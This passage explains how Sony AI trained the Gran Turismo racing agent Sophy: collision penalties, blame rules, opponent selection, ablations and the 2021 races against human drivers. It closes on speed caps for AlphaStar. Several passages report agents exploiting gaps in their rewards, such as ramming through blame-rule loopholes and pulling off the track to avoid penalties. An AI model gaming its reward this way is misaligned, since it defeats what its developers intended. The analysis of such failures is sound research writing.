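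A referee for *Nature* thought the paper overemphasized etiquette, which seemed to amount to a ban on certain collisions. The researchers replied that racing allows some collisions and that the criteria are imprecise and depend on context. They had only rough proxy measures of good conduct, so they also used the impressions of skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital.

### How large should the penalty be?

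An example with invented numbers shows why the size of a penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a pass is worth 4 points and staying behind is worth nothing. If the rival leaves no gap, the agent can pass only by ramming, which always causes contact. If there is a gap, it can try to pass cleanly, which causes contact one time in four. Assume both methods always succeed and the agent receives a penalty of *c* only for contact it causes.

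Ramming is worth 4 − *c*, which is positive whenever *c* is below 4. A clean attempt is worth 4 − *c*/4, which is positive whenever *c* is below 16.

| Penalty | Value of ramming | Value of a clean attempt | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +3.5 | To pass through gaps and ram when there are none |
| 8 | −4 | +2 | To pass through gaps and otherwise wait |
| 20 | −16 | −1 | To stay behind |

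Any penalty between 4 and 16 gives the desired behaviour. This range is comfortable, but it depends on knowing who caused each collision.

The any-collision term penalizes the agent for all contact. Suppose that in another quarter of the agent's clean attempts, the rival turns into it. The average penalty for a clean attempt is then *c*/2, so the attempt is worthwhile only if *c* is below 8. Ramming always causes contact, so *c* must still be above 4 to deter it, and the workable range shrinks to between 4 and 8.

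The choice of penalty also affects how the agent defends. Suppose a rival attacks from behind and hits the agent half the time if the agent holds its line, while giving way loses the agent 4 points. If the agent is penalized only for contact it causes, it should always hold its line. If it is penalized *c* points for any contact, it loses *c*/2 points on average by holding its line, so when *c* is above 8 it does better to move aside, and a rough driver can force it to give way.

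Staying behind may be risky too. If a following car hits the agent one time in five while it waits, waiting carries an expected penalty of *c*/5. Ramming is then better than waiting when *c* is below 5 points instead of 4, and a clean attempt is better when *c* is below about 13 instead of 8. The agent has less reason to hold back because it might be penalized anyway. It can still avoid the risk by leaving the fight altogether, as Sony AI saw when it trained an agent with very large collision penalties. The agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

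The example also shows why the team combined penalties. If a blame rule misses one kind of ramming, that kind goes unpenalised, however large the rule's penalty is. A flat penalty of 5 for all contact makes any ramming that gains a single place a net loss, but a ram that gains two places, worth 8, would still be a net gain. Raising the flat penalty to 9 would deter that ram, but a clean attempt with a one-in-two chance of contact would then lose 4.5 on average, more than the 4 that a place is worth. A penalty of 5 for all contact, plus another 4 for contact that the rule attributes to the agent, avoids this. The penalty is then 9 for ramming that the rule detects and 5 for ramming that it misses, while a clean attempt has an expected penalty of (9 + 5)/4 = 3.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.5.

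The developers can also set higher penalties for a more skilled agent without making it too timid to pass. An agent that causes or suffers contact in one in ten attempts to pass cleanly, instead of one in two, will still attempt passes with a penalty of up to 40.

### The week before the July 2021 race

The reward penalized early versions of Sophy for any collision. In their first tests against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers, they were sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when one approached. The team feared that opponents would learn to exploit this, and began writing the blame rules to penalize the agent only for collisions it caused.

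Agents trained with these rules rammed opponents in the internal test just over a week before the first public event, held on 2 July 2021. They also blocked too aggressively when someone tried to pass. Sony AI traces the problem to loopholes in the blame rules.

The main remedy combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for the worst kinds. The any-collision term closed the loopholes because every contact now brought a penalty. The two blame terms more strongly deterred clear offences without making the agent avoid every opponent. The team also adjusted the learning settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to choose the best, all within the week.

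The first agents had been timid with a penalty for any collision, but the team now relied on one again. Sony AI says it worked the second time because the agents had become much better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents. This matches the example, in which a lower risk of contact allows a larger penalty without preventing clean passes. Sony AI doesn't publish contact rates for the two generations of agent, so we can't check how much each reason contributed.

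### What changed before October

The July agents lost to a team of four leading human drivers, who then raced an improved version on 21 October. *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (Sony AI, 2022) describes the three faults that Sony AI found in the July race and how it fixed them in the 111 days between the events.

The first was a spin. Each July agent had two policies, a fast one for driving alone and a more conservative one for traffic, and one car switched from the first to the second in the middle of a corner. The traffic policy normally took a slower line, so it couldn't handle the car's speed and position and lost control. The team replaced the pair with one policy for both situations, which had four hidden layers of 2,048 units instead of two of 3,072. It took longer to train. Sony AI describes it as equally fast alone, but the researchers told *Nature*'s referees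 that it was slightly slower than the policy trained for driving alone, though still essentially superhuman.

The second was hesitation. Sophy drove more slowly than it could when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. Its training data contained few such situations, and it had come to rely on a signal that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres. The team removed that signal so that Sophy had to use each car's distance and speed, and added practice at catching distant rivals.

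The third fault came on the last lap at Sarthe. Sophy passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, but when he tried to retake the position, Sophy braked and let him through. Its training opponents had never been fast enough to catch up once passed, so it had little experience of defending. The team built faster opponents that still drove well, and added a test that rejected agents that braked in the same situation.

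Two of these faults were forms of timidity, which Sony AI attributes to gaps in the agent's experience and to a misleading input. It doesn't mention lowering the collision penalties, which might seem the natural cure. Wurman and colleagues say that they also made "small modifications to some features and rewards" but don't list them. The October agent was bolder and faster, but so many things changed at once that the races can't show which change made it bolder.

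### How Sophy learned to use the penalties

Sophy learned from this reward using a method called quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC). As in the vision-based agent, an actor drives and a critic rates its choices. Sophy's actor chooses the steering and the throttle or brake. "Soft" refers to a small bonus for keeping some randomness in these choices, which encourages the agent to explore.

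An ordinary critic predicts only the average future reward. Suppose going for a gap gains the agent 4 points three times in four and loses it 8 the rest of the time. The average is 1, the same as for a manoeuvre that always gains 1 point. Sophy's critic can distinguish the two because it predicts 32 quantiles, points that trace the spread of possible outcomes. This doesn't make the agent more cautious by itself, since the actor still aims for the highest average, but it helps the critic represent races in which similar situations end very differently.

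The critic learns from short stretches of driving. After *N* steps, the target for its *i*th quantile is

*y*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + … + γ<sup>N−1</sup>*r*<sub>t+N</sub> + γ<sup>N</sup> [*Z*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>t+N</sub>, *a*′) − α ln π(*a*′ | *s*<sub>t+N</sub>)],

where *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the critic's own estimate of that quantile for the situation *N* steps later, *a*′ is the action the policy would choose there, and the last part is the bonus for randomness, with α = 0.01. The October agent used *N* = 7, so each target contained 0.7 seconds of real rewards before the critic's estimate took over. A bump therefore counted directly against the choices made in the 0.7 seconds before it. To stop the critic from becoming too optimistic, the researchers trained two and took the estimate from the one with the lower average. The terms with squared speeds sometimes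 produced penalties so large that they destabilised the critic, so the researchers also limited the size of each adjustment to it.

The agent would have learned some skills very slowly by practising whole races. To make a slingshot pass, for example, it must follow close behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pull out at the right moment. It may get that chance a few times in a race or not at all. If the opponent always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this "the exposure problem", because the agent depends on its opponents to create the situation.

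The researchers trained Gran Turismo Sophy by starting it in chosen situations. In the basic exercises, it drove for 150 seconds with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, and the researchers varied the positions, speeds, gaps and rival drivers. With advice from a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver, they added exercises for moments that tend to decide races. At Sarthe these were eight-car starts, slipstream passes and the final chicane in light traffic. In the slipstream exercise, simple controllers steered the opponents along set paths so that the agent had to learn to pass on either side. If the agent lost control during a test at Sarthe, the system saved the state just before the mistake and started another exercise from it. All the exercises ran throughout training, with no progression from easy to hard.

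The agent learned from a memory of its past driving, called a replay buffer, which held ten million short sequences. At each training step it drew 1,024 of them. When the draws were entirely random, a batch could contain too few race starts or slipstream passes, and the agent often lost skills it had already learned. The researchers therefore split the memory into eight to ten tables by type of exercise and drew a fixed share of each batch from each table. Training on a track with traffic took 7 to 12 days, because the game runs only in real time. For the rematch, 20 PlayStations ran for 12 days.

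Sophy also needed a description of the cars around it. The team first tried virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction, but these gave no speeds and could miss a car between two rays. A grid around the agent gave more detail, but its values jumped whenever a car crossed from one cell to another. The final version listed the cars ahead and the cars behind separately, in order of race position, and covered up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind.

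Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October event, when Sophy and an opponent were side by side on a straight. Moving the two cars closer together in the data did not lead the critic to rate steering away or braking as the better choice, but it sharply lowered the critic's rating for steering towards the opponent. In that situation at least, the agent had learned to avoid causing contact without keeping away from other cars.

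### Choosing opponents

Sony AI tested how much Sophy's mixed set of training opponents mattered by training five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents. The agents then raced in teams of four against four copies of the October Sophy at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that a steward might penalise.

Agents trained only against the built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions, because they had met too little variety to learn how to drive around other opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents, which often caused accidents, learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away and raced poorly. The mixture used for the October agent, which combined built-in drivers with well-behaved older agents, produced the best results in both points and collisions.

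Agents trained against aggressive opponents became timid, even though they had the same reward as the others. In the worked example, aggressive opponents would raise the chance of contact in every passing attempt, which lowers the largest penalty at which passing is still worthwhile. The right size of a penalty therefore depends on the opponents as well as the rest of the reward, and a developer who changes the opponents may have to adjust the penalty again. The team chose the training opponents by hand for this reason.

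### What happened when the researchers removed each part

Wurman and colleagues tested the parts of the method in two sets of ablations. The first measured lap times at Lago Maggiore with no other cars on the track, averaged over five training runs. The full July method averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within the track limits on 98 per cent of laps. Removing the off-course penalty slowed the average lap to 115.07 seconds and reduced the share of clean laps to 90 per cent.

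With an older kind of reward, a constant penalty for every step until the lap ended, the agent never learned to complete the track. The standard version of the algorithm, without the quantiles, was more than half a second slower, and the researchers say it would not have beaten the best human time there. They told the referees that they had a hypothesis about why the quantiles helped but had not investigated it. Using more steps of real reward also shortened the average lap, from 115.95 seconds with one step to 114.86 with three and 114.47 with five. Seven and nine steps both gave just under 114.4, and the team moved to seven for October.

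The second set measured racing. Teams compete for 39 points in each race, so a score of 19.5 is a tie. The researchers chose a slightly weaker version of Sophy for the opponents to make the differences clearer.

| Version | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.73 |
| Slipstream practice without controlled opponents | 19.41 |
| No slipstream practice | 18.57 |
| No slipstream practice and a single replay table | 16.73 |
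| No passing reward | 14.88 |

The passing reward mattered most, as the agent scored almost five points fewer per race without it. Dividing the memory by skill added nearly two points, even in a version with no slipstream practice to protect. Controlled opponents added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. In a separate test of slipstream passing, the success rate fluctuated during training even with the full method.

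The researchers also trained agents without some or all of the collision penalties and raced them at Sarthe against copies of the October Sophy. One version lacked only the any-collision penalty, and the other lacked all three. Both were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. The first version is more informative because it kept both terms meant to assign blame. Those terms alone did not produce acceptable driving, which supports the team's account of the loopholes. The chart of these results has a scale that runs to 120 questionable collisions, compared with 50 for the experiment with different opponents, so removing penalties seems to have done more harm than choosing the wrong opponents.

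These tests used a rough measure of collisions and had other agents as opponents, and people may provoke contact that another Sophy would not. The drivers' and stewards' judgement is better evidence of bad conduct, but the paper gives only their verdict and no scores. The ablations compare only the presence and absence of each penalty, so they do not show how the agent's behaviour changes as a penalty grows, which is the subject of the worked example.

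### Judging agents after training

Even late in training, an agent could get slightly better at slipstream passes and slightly worse at chicanes from one saved version to the next, so training did not end with a single best agent. The team saved thousands of versions and filtered them by lap time, track limits and collisions. It then tested the remaining versions on set exercises, and a committee reviewed the scores and videos and chose those that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. These raced each other in a tournament, and Polyphony Digital's test drivers tried the finalists.

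The start at Sarthe needed the most judgement. Eight cars accelerate together from a standstill into a tight chicane, and there was always some bumping in races against people. The researchers tried many variations of the reward to find one that produced driving the test drivers accepted without the agent losing too many places. For the October race they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterwards.

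A referee for *Nature* objected that human expertise had shaped everything, including the reward, the opponents and the final choice of agent, which conflicted with the idea of an agent that learns from its environment. In their reply in *Nature*, the researchers accepted this description and argued that systems which must respect social norms will need human involvement. Training also could not exploit blind spots in the committee's judgment the way it could exploit gaps in the blame rules. The agent collected reward millions of times, which gave it many chances to find those gaps, whereas the committee saw only a few finished agents, none of which had trained against its verdicts.

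Later researchers have tried to use other AI models for both jobs. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, point out that most people recognise good sportsmanship when they see it but would struggle to express it as a number. In their system, a language model writes several candidate reward functions from a short description of the goal. After agents train on these functions, a model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs and picks the best. A person comments on the winner, and the language model writes a new set of functions.

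Training takes a lot of compute, so from the second round on the system first checks each new reward function against the video model's earlier choices. A function that matches *P* of *n* past preferences scores (2*P* − *n*)/*n*, which is 1 for matching all of them, 0 for matching half and −1 for matching none. Matching eight out of ten, for example, gives a score of 0.6. The system then trains with only the highest-scoring functions.

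Ma and colleagues report agents that can compete with Sophy, but they tested one car on one track, and all the human comments came from one member of the team. The method depends on the video model telling good driving from bad as well as a person can. If the model misses a subtle nudge, the system may keep a reward function that encourages nudging and base the next round of candidates on it.

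## How stewards, races and players judged Sophy's conduct

Sophy's developers could count how often its car touched another, but they had no automatic way to tell whether a steward would punish the contact. They relied on people to choose which version of the agent would race and then to referee the races.

### Choosing one driver from thousands of versions

In a race, stewards review an incident as soon as it happens and may let it pass, give a warning or give a penalty. Nobody could do this for every race between agents in training, so for internal comparisons Wurman and colleagues used a count of questionable collisions, averaged over ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. They could rank agents by this count, but not determine who was at fault in a collision.

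In the first stage of selection, the team narrowed thousands of saved versions to those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other version was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose version A laps in 114.4 seconds with two collisions, B in 114.6 with none, and C in 114.7 with one. A and B both stay because A is faster and B has fewer collisions, but C goes because B is faster and has fewer collisions. This let the team filter versions without deciding how many tenths of a second a collision is worth.

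The committee that reviewed the scores and videos made that decision. In the tournament that followed, the team used the same points system as the public event and also looked at collisions. The committee then picked the versions that seemed most likely to beat the human drivers with the fewest penalties.

The final trials against Polyphony Digital's test drivers mattered because the earlier stages involved only machines. In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer* (2023), project leader Peter Wurman said that races against other agents don't show whether Sophy is ready for the variety of human driving styles. The testers were not fully independent, since Polyphony Digital is a Sony company, but a week before the July race they were willing to say that the agent would face disqualification.

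### The races of July and October 2021

In time trials in July, Sophy was faster than three leading drivers, who each tried to beat its lap time on one track while watching a "ghost" of its car. Emily Jones was 1.55 seconds slower at Seaside, Valerio Gallo 0.22 seconds slower at Maggiore and Igor Fraga 1.81 seconds slower at Sarthe.

The team races were harder. Four copies of Sophy raced the same four Japanese drivers in both events, at Polyphony Digital's headquarters in Tokyo. First to eighth place earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The table gives the scores. The July scores for individual races were calculated from the total and from the finishing order that Sony AI published for Sarthe.

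| Race | July 2021, Sophy–humans | October 2021, Sophy–humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

In July, Sophy won the first two races and led by two points. At Sarthe, the human drivers took the first two places at the start. The best Sophy car had qualified nearly 1.5 seconds faster, but it followed about a second behind them until the last lap. It then passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, but braked when he tried to retake the position. The humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh.

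In October, Sophy took the first two places in all three races. The start at Sarthe was chaotic again. The Sophy car in pole position collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last, but it passed Yamanaka for the lead on the fourth lap and won. In that race, stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Both sides also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track, mostly in the final chicane. Wurman and colleagues say that Sarthe had the most incidents of the three races.

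Sophy, which had been trained to be a good sport, received two contact penalties and the human drivers received one. That difference is too small to show that Sophy drove worse, and the count leaves out contact that stewards chose to overlook. The drivers reran the race straight afterwards as a friendly, with Sophy using its more cautious starting policy throughout, and the result was similar. Wurman and colleagues give no penalty figures for that race.

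Sophy also handled its rivals' penalties badly. When a car ahead had a penalty to serve, a human driver would often wait for it to slow down and then pass easily. Sophy attacked at once, risking contact for a place it would soon have gained anyway. This is poor planning, though the driver in front may mistake it for bad manners.

### Too aggressive or too timid?

Participants disagree about what went wrong in July. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (2022), Sophy was at times too aggressive and at times too timid, and its penalties were a key reason for the defeat. Takuma Miyazono, one of the four drivers, told the magazine that Sophy entered corners so hard that it pushed cars off the track, and that the human drivers had to hold back to avoid it.

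Michael Spranger, Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that after the warning about aggression, the team lost the race because the agent was not aggressive enough. Sony AI's own post-mortem matches his account. It attributes the loss to a spin and two forms of timidity, and doesn't mention penalties.

Both accounts can be true, because Sophy could be aggressive in some situations and timid in others. Miyazono described corners, where cars compete for the same piece of road. Sony AI analysed straights and long gaps, where Sophy had little experience of the right behaviour. But the two accounts give different reasons for the loss, and nobody has published a penalty count for July, which would help to decide between them. The post-mortem has more specific evidence. For example, the Sophy car that spun set the fastest lap of the night once it was driving alone.

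The points also fit the post-mortem better. The two teams' cars alternated on the starting grid, and the team with the fastest qualifying time got first, third, fifth and seventh. Sophy qualified fastest at Sarthe in July. If no car had changed places in that race, Sophy would have scored 44 points to the humans' 34 and won the whole event 84–72, but it scored 14 points fewer.

Yamanaka's pass accounts for only a few of the points by which Sophy lost. If Sophy had kept second place, the humans would still have won 82–74. Sophy lost more points by dropping places at the start and then failing to catch the leaders. The researchers told Nature's referees that the July agent was poor at starts and slow to close gaps.

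Sophy's aggressive driving may have helped it in July. If the human drivers slowed in corners to avoid a crash, they lost time that Sophy did not, which would have helped offset its penalties. Removing the aggression without changing anything else could then have made the score worse.

### How much of the improvement came from better conduct?

Between July and October, the team changed much about Sophy and its training, including the network and the opponents, tested it against top drivers every week or two, and kept tuning it. Comparing the July and October agents therefore can't isolate the effect of conduct, and no published experiment changes only the conduct penalties between them.

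Sophy was already fast in July, so raw speed can't explain much of its improvement by October. But the October policy was much faster than the one Sophy used in traffic in July, and the researchers told the referees that the human drivers could no longer get away from it. In the researchers' own tests, the October agents consistently beat the July ones.

Comparing the starting grid with the results roughly separates qualifying speed from racing. Sophy's cars started all three October races in the odd-numbered places. If every car had finished where it started, Sophy would have won 88–68. It won 104–52, so 20 points of its 52-point margin match its starting places and the other 32 came from places gained during the races. Some of those gains also came from speed, since a faster car can pass more easily.

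How much of the improvement between the two events came from better conduct depends on how conduct is defined. Wurman uses "etiquette" to mean the ability to balance aggression and timidity, and the MIT Technology Review article identifies this balance as the main difference between the events. By that definition, much of the improvement counts as conduct, because the agent stopped giving way and slowing down unnecessarily.

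The evidence is much weaker if conduct means only avoiding fouls. Sophy still received two contact penalties at Sarthe, and without a July figure we can't tell whether that was an improvement. The clearest benefit of clean driving is that it let Sophy take part at all, since Polyphony Digital's testers would otherwise have expected it to be disqualified.

Miyazono's testimony supports the view that Sophy came to treat other drivers better. He said that in October it left just enough space when two cars went into a corner side by side, and that "it really does feel like you're racing with another person." His praise is more convincing because he was frank about the July agent in the same interview.

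J. Christian Gerdes, the peer reviewer who works on automated race cars, also changed his mind. After the July races, he had struggled to find evidence that Sophy could do much more than drive a fast line and pass on a straight. He pointed out that a car that is quicker on its own needs little skill at passing, because it stays in front once it gets there. After the October races, once the researchers had given him full videos, he wrote that the results showed respect for the etiquette needed to drive safely with people. Gerdes did not work for Sony, but he was reviewing a scientific paper and did not rule on each incident as a steward would.

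There were also only two events, with four drivers. The researchers noted that the humans had a harder time in October and thought Sophy's improvement was probably the cause. The drivers had three more months to practise with the same cars on the same tracks, so if anything they should have been better prepared.

### Manners for ordinary players

Sony then had to make Sophy suitable for players who were not champions. Experts can roughly predict what a fast car alongside them will do next, but beginners may brake in the wrong place or swerve. A Sony AI press release (2022) describes testing Sophy against opponents ranging from professional racers to Gran Turismo novices, and training it to drive more like a person, including in how it steered and avoided penalties. That November, Gallo, Fraga, Jones and Miyazono raced it in a Monaco exhibition on the newer Gran Turismo 7.

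Players could race Sophy from 21 February 2023, in a temporary mode. Sophy had often put two wheels on the grass, which the game allows, but for this release the team encouraged it to stay between the track's lines. Jones thought she could manage that move perhaps one time in a hundred. Wurman told Digital Trends that Polyphony Digital wanted the agent to set an extremely good example of racing style, and that a real race car could not use the grass in quite that way. He said the new version was still very fast but a little cleaner.

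Unlike the collision penalties, this limit was meant to keep Sophy's driving useful to the players who were supposed to learn from it. A line that depends on the game's lenient grass and on exact control would teach them something they could rarely use. A car with two wheels on the grass doesn't hurt anyone. Human players are free to drive that way, so the limit held Sophy to a stricter standard than the rules did, as OpenAI had done when it slowed OpenAI Five's reactions.

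Spranger described the agent's driving as "competitive but polite." He said it would pressure a player and try to pass, but would leave some space and would not divebomb (brake very late to force a way down the inside of a corner). Wurman added that it would take advantage of a player's mistakes.

Sony AI has since released several more versions.

| Version | Release | Where players met it | What Sony reported about conduct |
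|---|---|---|---|
| Race Together mode | February 2023 | Four circuits, for a limited time | Stays within the lines more and leaves space |
| 2.0 | November 2023 | More than 340 cars on nine tracks, permanently | No specific change |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More than 500 cars on 19 tracks, in races that players set up | More sportsmanship, "finesse" and "temperament" |
| 3.0 | December 2025 | A paid add-on with 50 new races, including 24-hour ones | The most authentic AI racing behaviour so far, according to Polyphony Digital |

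Sony AI worked with Polyphony Digital on version 2.1 to find a balance that players of all levels would enjoy. But Sony AI doesn't define "temperament" or publish contact figures from before and after the change, so outsiders can't check whether version 2.1 treated players better than 2.0 did.

The number of cars and tracks makes conduct much harder to check. In 2021 a committee chose agents for three combinations of car and track. Version 2.0 could drive each of its 340 cars on nine types of dry tyre and nine tracks, or 340 × 9 × 9 = 27,540 combinations. A car with less grip needs more room to stop, so an agent that is courteous in one combination could hit other players' cars in another. Sony AI used automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations to meet its release deadlines, but doesn't say whether the tests covered sportsmanship.

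Nearly all these descriptions come from Sony, its partners or champions who raced at its events. The Digital Trends interview took place before the public could play against Sophy, so it records what the developers expected. Miyazono's is again the most useful outside opinion, because he compared Sophy with a human opponent in both his interview and the 2022 press release. But he is one of the best drivers in the world, so his opinion can't show how a beginner feels with Sophy close behind. Stewards could provide better evidence by reviewing recordings of ordinary players' races without knowing which car was Sophy's.

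### Can a description replace the judges?

Elia Kaufmann, a University of Zurich researcher who had worked on an earlier Gran Turismo agent, told MIT Technology Review that people still decided which of Sophy's behaviours counted as good etiquette. He thought it would be interesting to automate this. Ma and colleagues attempted something close to this with a system that writes rewards from requests such as "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship."

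OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, receives the request and a list of the quantities the game can report. It doesn't see the game's code, so it relies on its prior knowledge of physics and racing. It writes a reward as several simple parts and chooses the weight of each, which Wurman's team did by hand for Sophy's eight terms. If the reward code fails to run on random inputs, the model gets the error message and tries again.

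The system trains one agent for each reward it keeps. The video model that compares the agents in pairs is GPT-4.1, which also receives their driving data. For *N* agents there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents need ten comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each agent *i* a positive score *b*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that the judge prefers agent *i* to agent *j* with probability

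*b*<sub>i</sub> / (*b*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>).

An agent with a score of 3 should therefore win three out of four comparisons against an agent with a score of 1. Elo ratings work the same way, except that here the agents compete for the judge's approval instead of racing each other. The agent with the highest score goes on to the next round.

Training a standard Sophy takes 1,500 epochs (rounds of updates), or about ten days with one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Ma and colleagues trained each trial agent for 300 epochs, which would take about two days at that pace, and let later agents learn partly from the recorded driving of the previous round's winner. They used the full 1,500 epochs only for the final reward. The judge therefore chose between agents that had probably not finished learning, and an agent's conduct might change with more training, as Sophy's did.

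The researchers ran the whole process ten times and compared the resulting agents with a version of Sophy trained on its experts' reward and with a player who had more than 25 years' experience of the series. Their main measure was average finishing place, which they charted for all ten runs, the best five and the best one. They conclude that the system can match Sophy's performance with little human work. But an agent can gain places by pushing rivals aside, so finishing place can't measure sportsmanship. Judging conduct would require a separate count of contacts or, better, stewards' verdicts.

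The video's frame rate also limits what the judge can notice. At ten frames a second, a car closing on another at 10 km/h gains about 28 centimetres between frames, so a light touch might appear in a single frame or fall between two. The driving data could fill the gap, but only if the model reads it closely enough to spot the moment of contact.

### Adjusting a finished driver

A developer who wants to change only one of Sophy's habits may not need a new reward. Residual-MPPI, a method from a team led by Berkeley researchers, leaves Sophy's trained policy unchanged and adds a planner that uses model predictive control, a standard robotics technique. The planner tries out possible sequences of actions in a model of the car, scores the predicted results, carries out the start of the best plan and then plans again from the new position. A developer can change how the car drives by changing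 what the planner scores, without retraining the policy.

Sony AI reports that this takes as few as 100 laps of data. The baseline, Residual-SAC, adapts the agent through further reinforcement learning and needs 80,000 laps for a similar change. At about two minutes a lap, 100 laps take a little over three hours. Driving 80,000 laps would take 111 days with one car and more than five days with 20 cars running at once on a PlayStation.

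The savings could matter for the commercial game, where developers may want one Sophy for beginners and another for experts. But Sony AI's examples are driving more conservatively, staying on course and following a user's preferences, and its summary has no measurements of how the customised agent treated other cars. Staying on course is easy to score because the game already records when a car leaves the track. A planner meant to make Sophy more courteous would need a score for courtesy, and the hand-written blame rules had failed to provide a reliable one. Conservative driving would be easier to score than courtesy, for example by rewarding a larger gap to the next car, but the July race had shown that an agent that keeps its distance can lose.

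## Which advantages make a match unfair

Gran Turismo already had stewards and written rules when Sony AI built Sophy, so the company knew roughly what counted as foul play. StarCraft and Dota have no rules for how fast players may click or how much they may see, because the human body already sets those limits. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore had to decide for themselves which of their agents' advantages were unfair.

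### DeepMind's argument for human limits

Vinyals and colleagues justify the limits DeepMind imposed on AlphaStar by pointing out that people can react only so quickly and act only so often. They argue that Blizzard designed StarCraft II with those human limits in mind, so removing them changes the nature of the game.

The claim that the game depends on these human limits rests on how its units are balanced against each other. Suppose a unit is expensive because each of its shots damages everything in a small circle. It is worth the price against a person, who can't scatter forty soldiers in the half-second before a shot lands. The unit is nearly worthless against a program that can, and so are the strategies built around it.

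Players discovered much of StarCraft's strategy themselves, and some standard techniques began as bugs in the original game. Because those players had human hands, the balance they arrived at depends on human limits, whether or not Blizzard planned it.

TLO's experience also suggests that the limits change how the game is played. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, he called AlphaStar's earlier play "a little bit degenerate" because it often favoured a single unit and ended games with one perfect attack. He saw more diverse strategies soon after DeepMind restricted AlphaStar's actions. This is one insider's impression, and DeepMind hasn't published a comparison of strategic variety with and without the cap.

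The conclusion also requires that the match test the game people play, a premise Vinyals and colleagues don't state. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Rodrigo Canaan and three co-authors discuss this idea and cite Peter Stone and colleagues, who proposed rules for football matches between robots and people that would preserve "the essence of the game". If the robots won, most people should agree that they had won at football, not at something like it. Under these rules, the robots could not run much faster than a person and could communicate only with sounds that people can hear.

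Whether a match needs to preserve the game depends on the match's purpose. Haomiao Huang argued that it was good for AlphaStar to exploit its speed, since DeepMind's research is meant to help solve real-world problems. An agent that manages a power grid, for example, should react as fast as it can. That is a good reason to study unrestricted agents, but it doesn't support a claim that an agent plays StarCraft better than people do. DeepMind wanted to make that comparison, so it needed the limits on AlphaStar.

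Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers. Their argument shows why some limits are needed but not what they should be.

### Is speed part of the skill?

Some strong StarCraft players think that people who argue about clicking speed misunderstand the game. Professionals can press keys much faster than they can give useful orders in a battle. In Korzekwa's replays, for example, MaNa's fastest five seconds came while he was warming up his fingers. On this view, players are limited by the time it takes to see which unit is in danger and decide what to do about it. Years of practice shorten that time, which accounts for much of the difference between professionals and amateurs. AlphaStar's bursts would then show fast thinking, and a cap on its clicking speed would handicap it at the skill the game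 tests.

The comparison between warming up and fighting is imperfect, though, because switching between two groups of units requires no aim, while rescuing a damaged unit means pointing at a small moving target. AlphaStar selects units directly, so its speed comes partly from quick decisions and partly from not having to aim. A developer could separate the two by giving an agent a simulated mouse with human momentum and error. If the agent still fought in the same way, the players would be right that input isn't the bottleneck. None of AlphaStar's published ablations tested this.

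A cap on an agent's speed can be useful even if speed is a legitimate skill. A win that depends on speed is weak evidence of any other skill, so researchers who want to know whether an agent plans well need to hold speed roughly constant.

I find this the better defence of the cap, but it means that the developers' claims should be narrow.

A StarCraft agent that wins under a cap on clicks has won while acting at close to human speed, but the cap doesn't limit how fast it thinks. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 with a reaction delay, could still judge the odds of a fight far faster than a human team. Developers limited clicks and reaction times partly because they are easy to measure.

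### Accuracy and the choice of a threshold

A cap that matches human speed still leaves the agent more accurate than human players, as Korzekwa's comparison of spam clicks and exact orders showed. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar also had weaknesses. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that it could place a click only to within about half the width of a mid-sized unit. TLO said it controlled some units better than people do and others worse, and that he had seen it blow up its own units with an area attack.

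It is hard to tell whether such strengths and weaknesses cancel out, because they have no common unit. Judging the balance by who wins would be circular, because the match is supposed to determine the winner. If developers adjusted the limits until the agent and a professional each won half their games, the score could not show which of them played better.

A more practical answer is to set the cap below human speed to allow for the agent's greater accuracy. Suppose one in four of a professional's clicks in battle misses its target. An agent that never misses would then need only 16 or 17 actions to match 22 human ones. AlphaStar's cap was 22 actions in five seconds, but lowering it to 11 barely changed its rating against other agents, so allowing for accuracy would probably not have weakened it much, at least against those opponents.

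A strict cap makes a win more convincing but a loss harder to interpret, since the agent may have lost because of the cap.

Any cap is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can show that 22 actions in five seconds is fair and 25 is not. Sports accept similarly arbitrary limits in weight classes, where a boxer may miss a division by a few grams. A threshold does little harm if the result would be the same on either side of it, and DeepMind's ablation suggests that this was true of AlphaStar's 22-action cap. The 2018 cap was worse because it allowed bursts of rapid actions.

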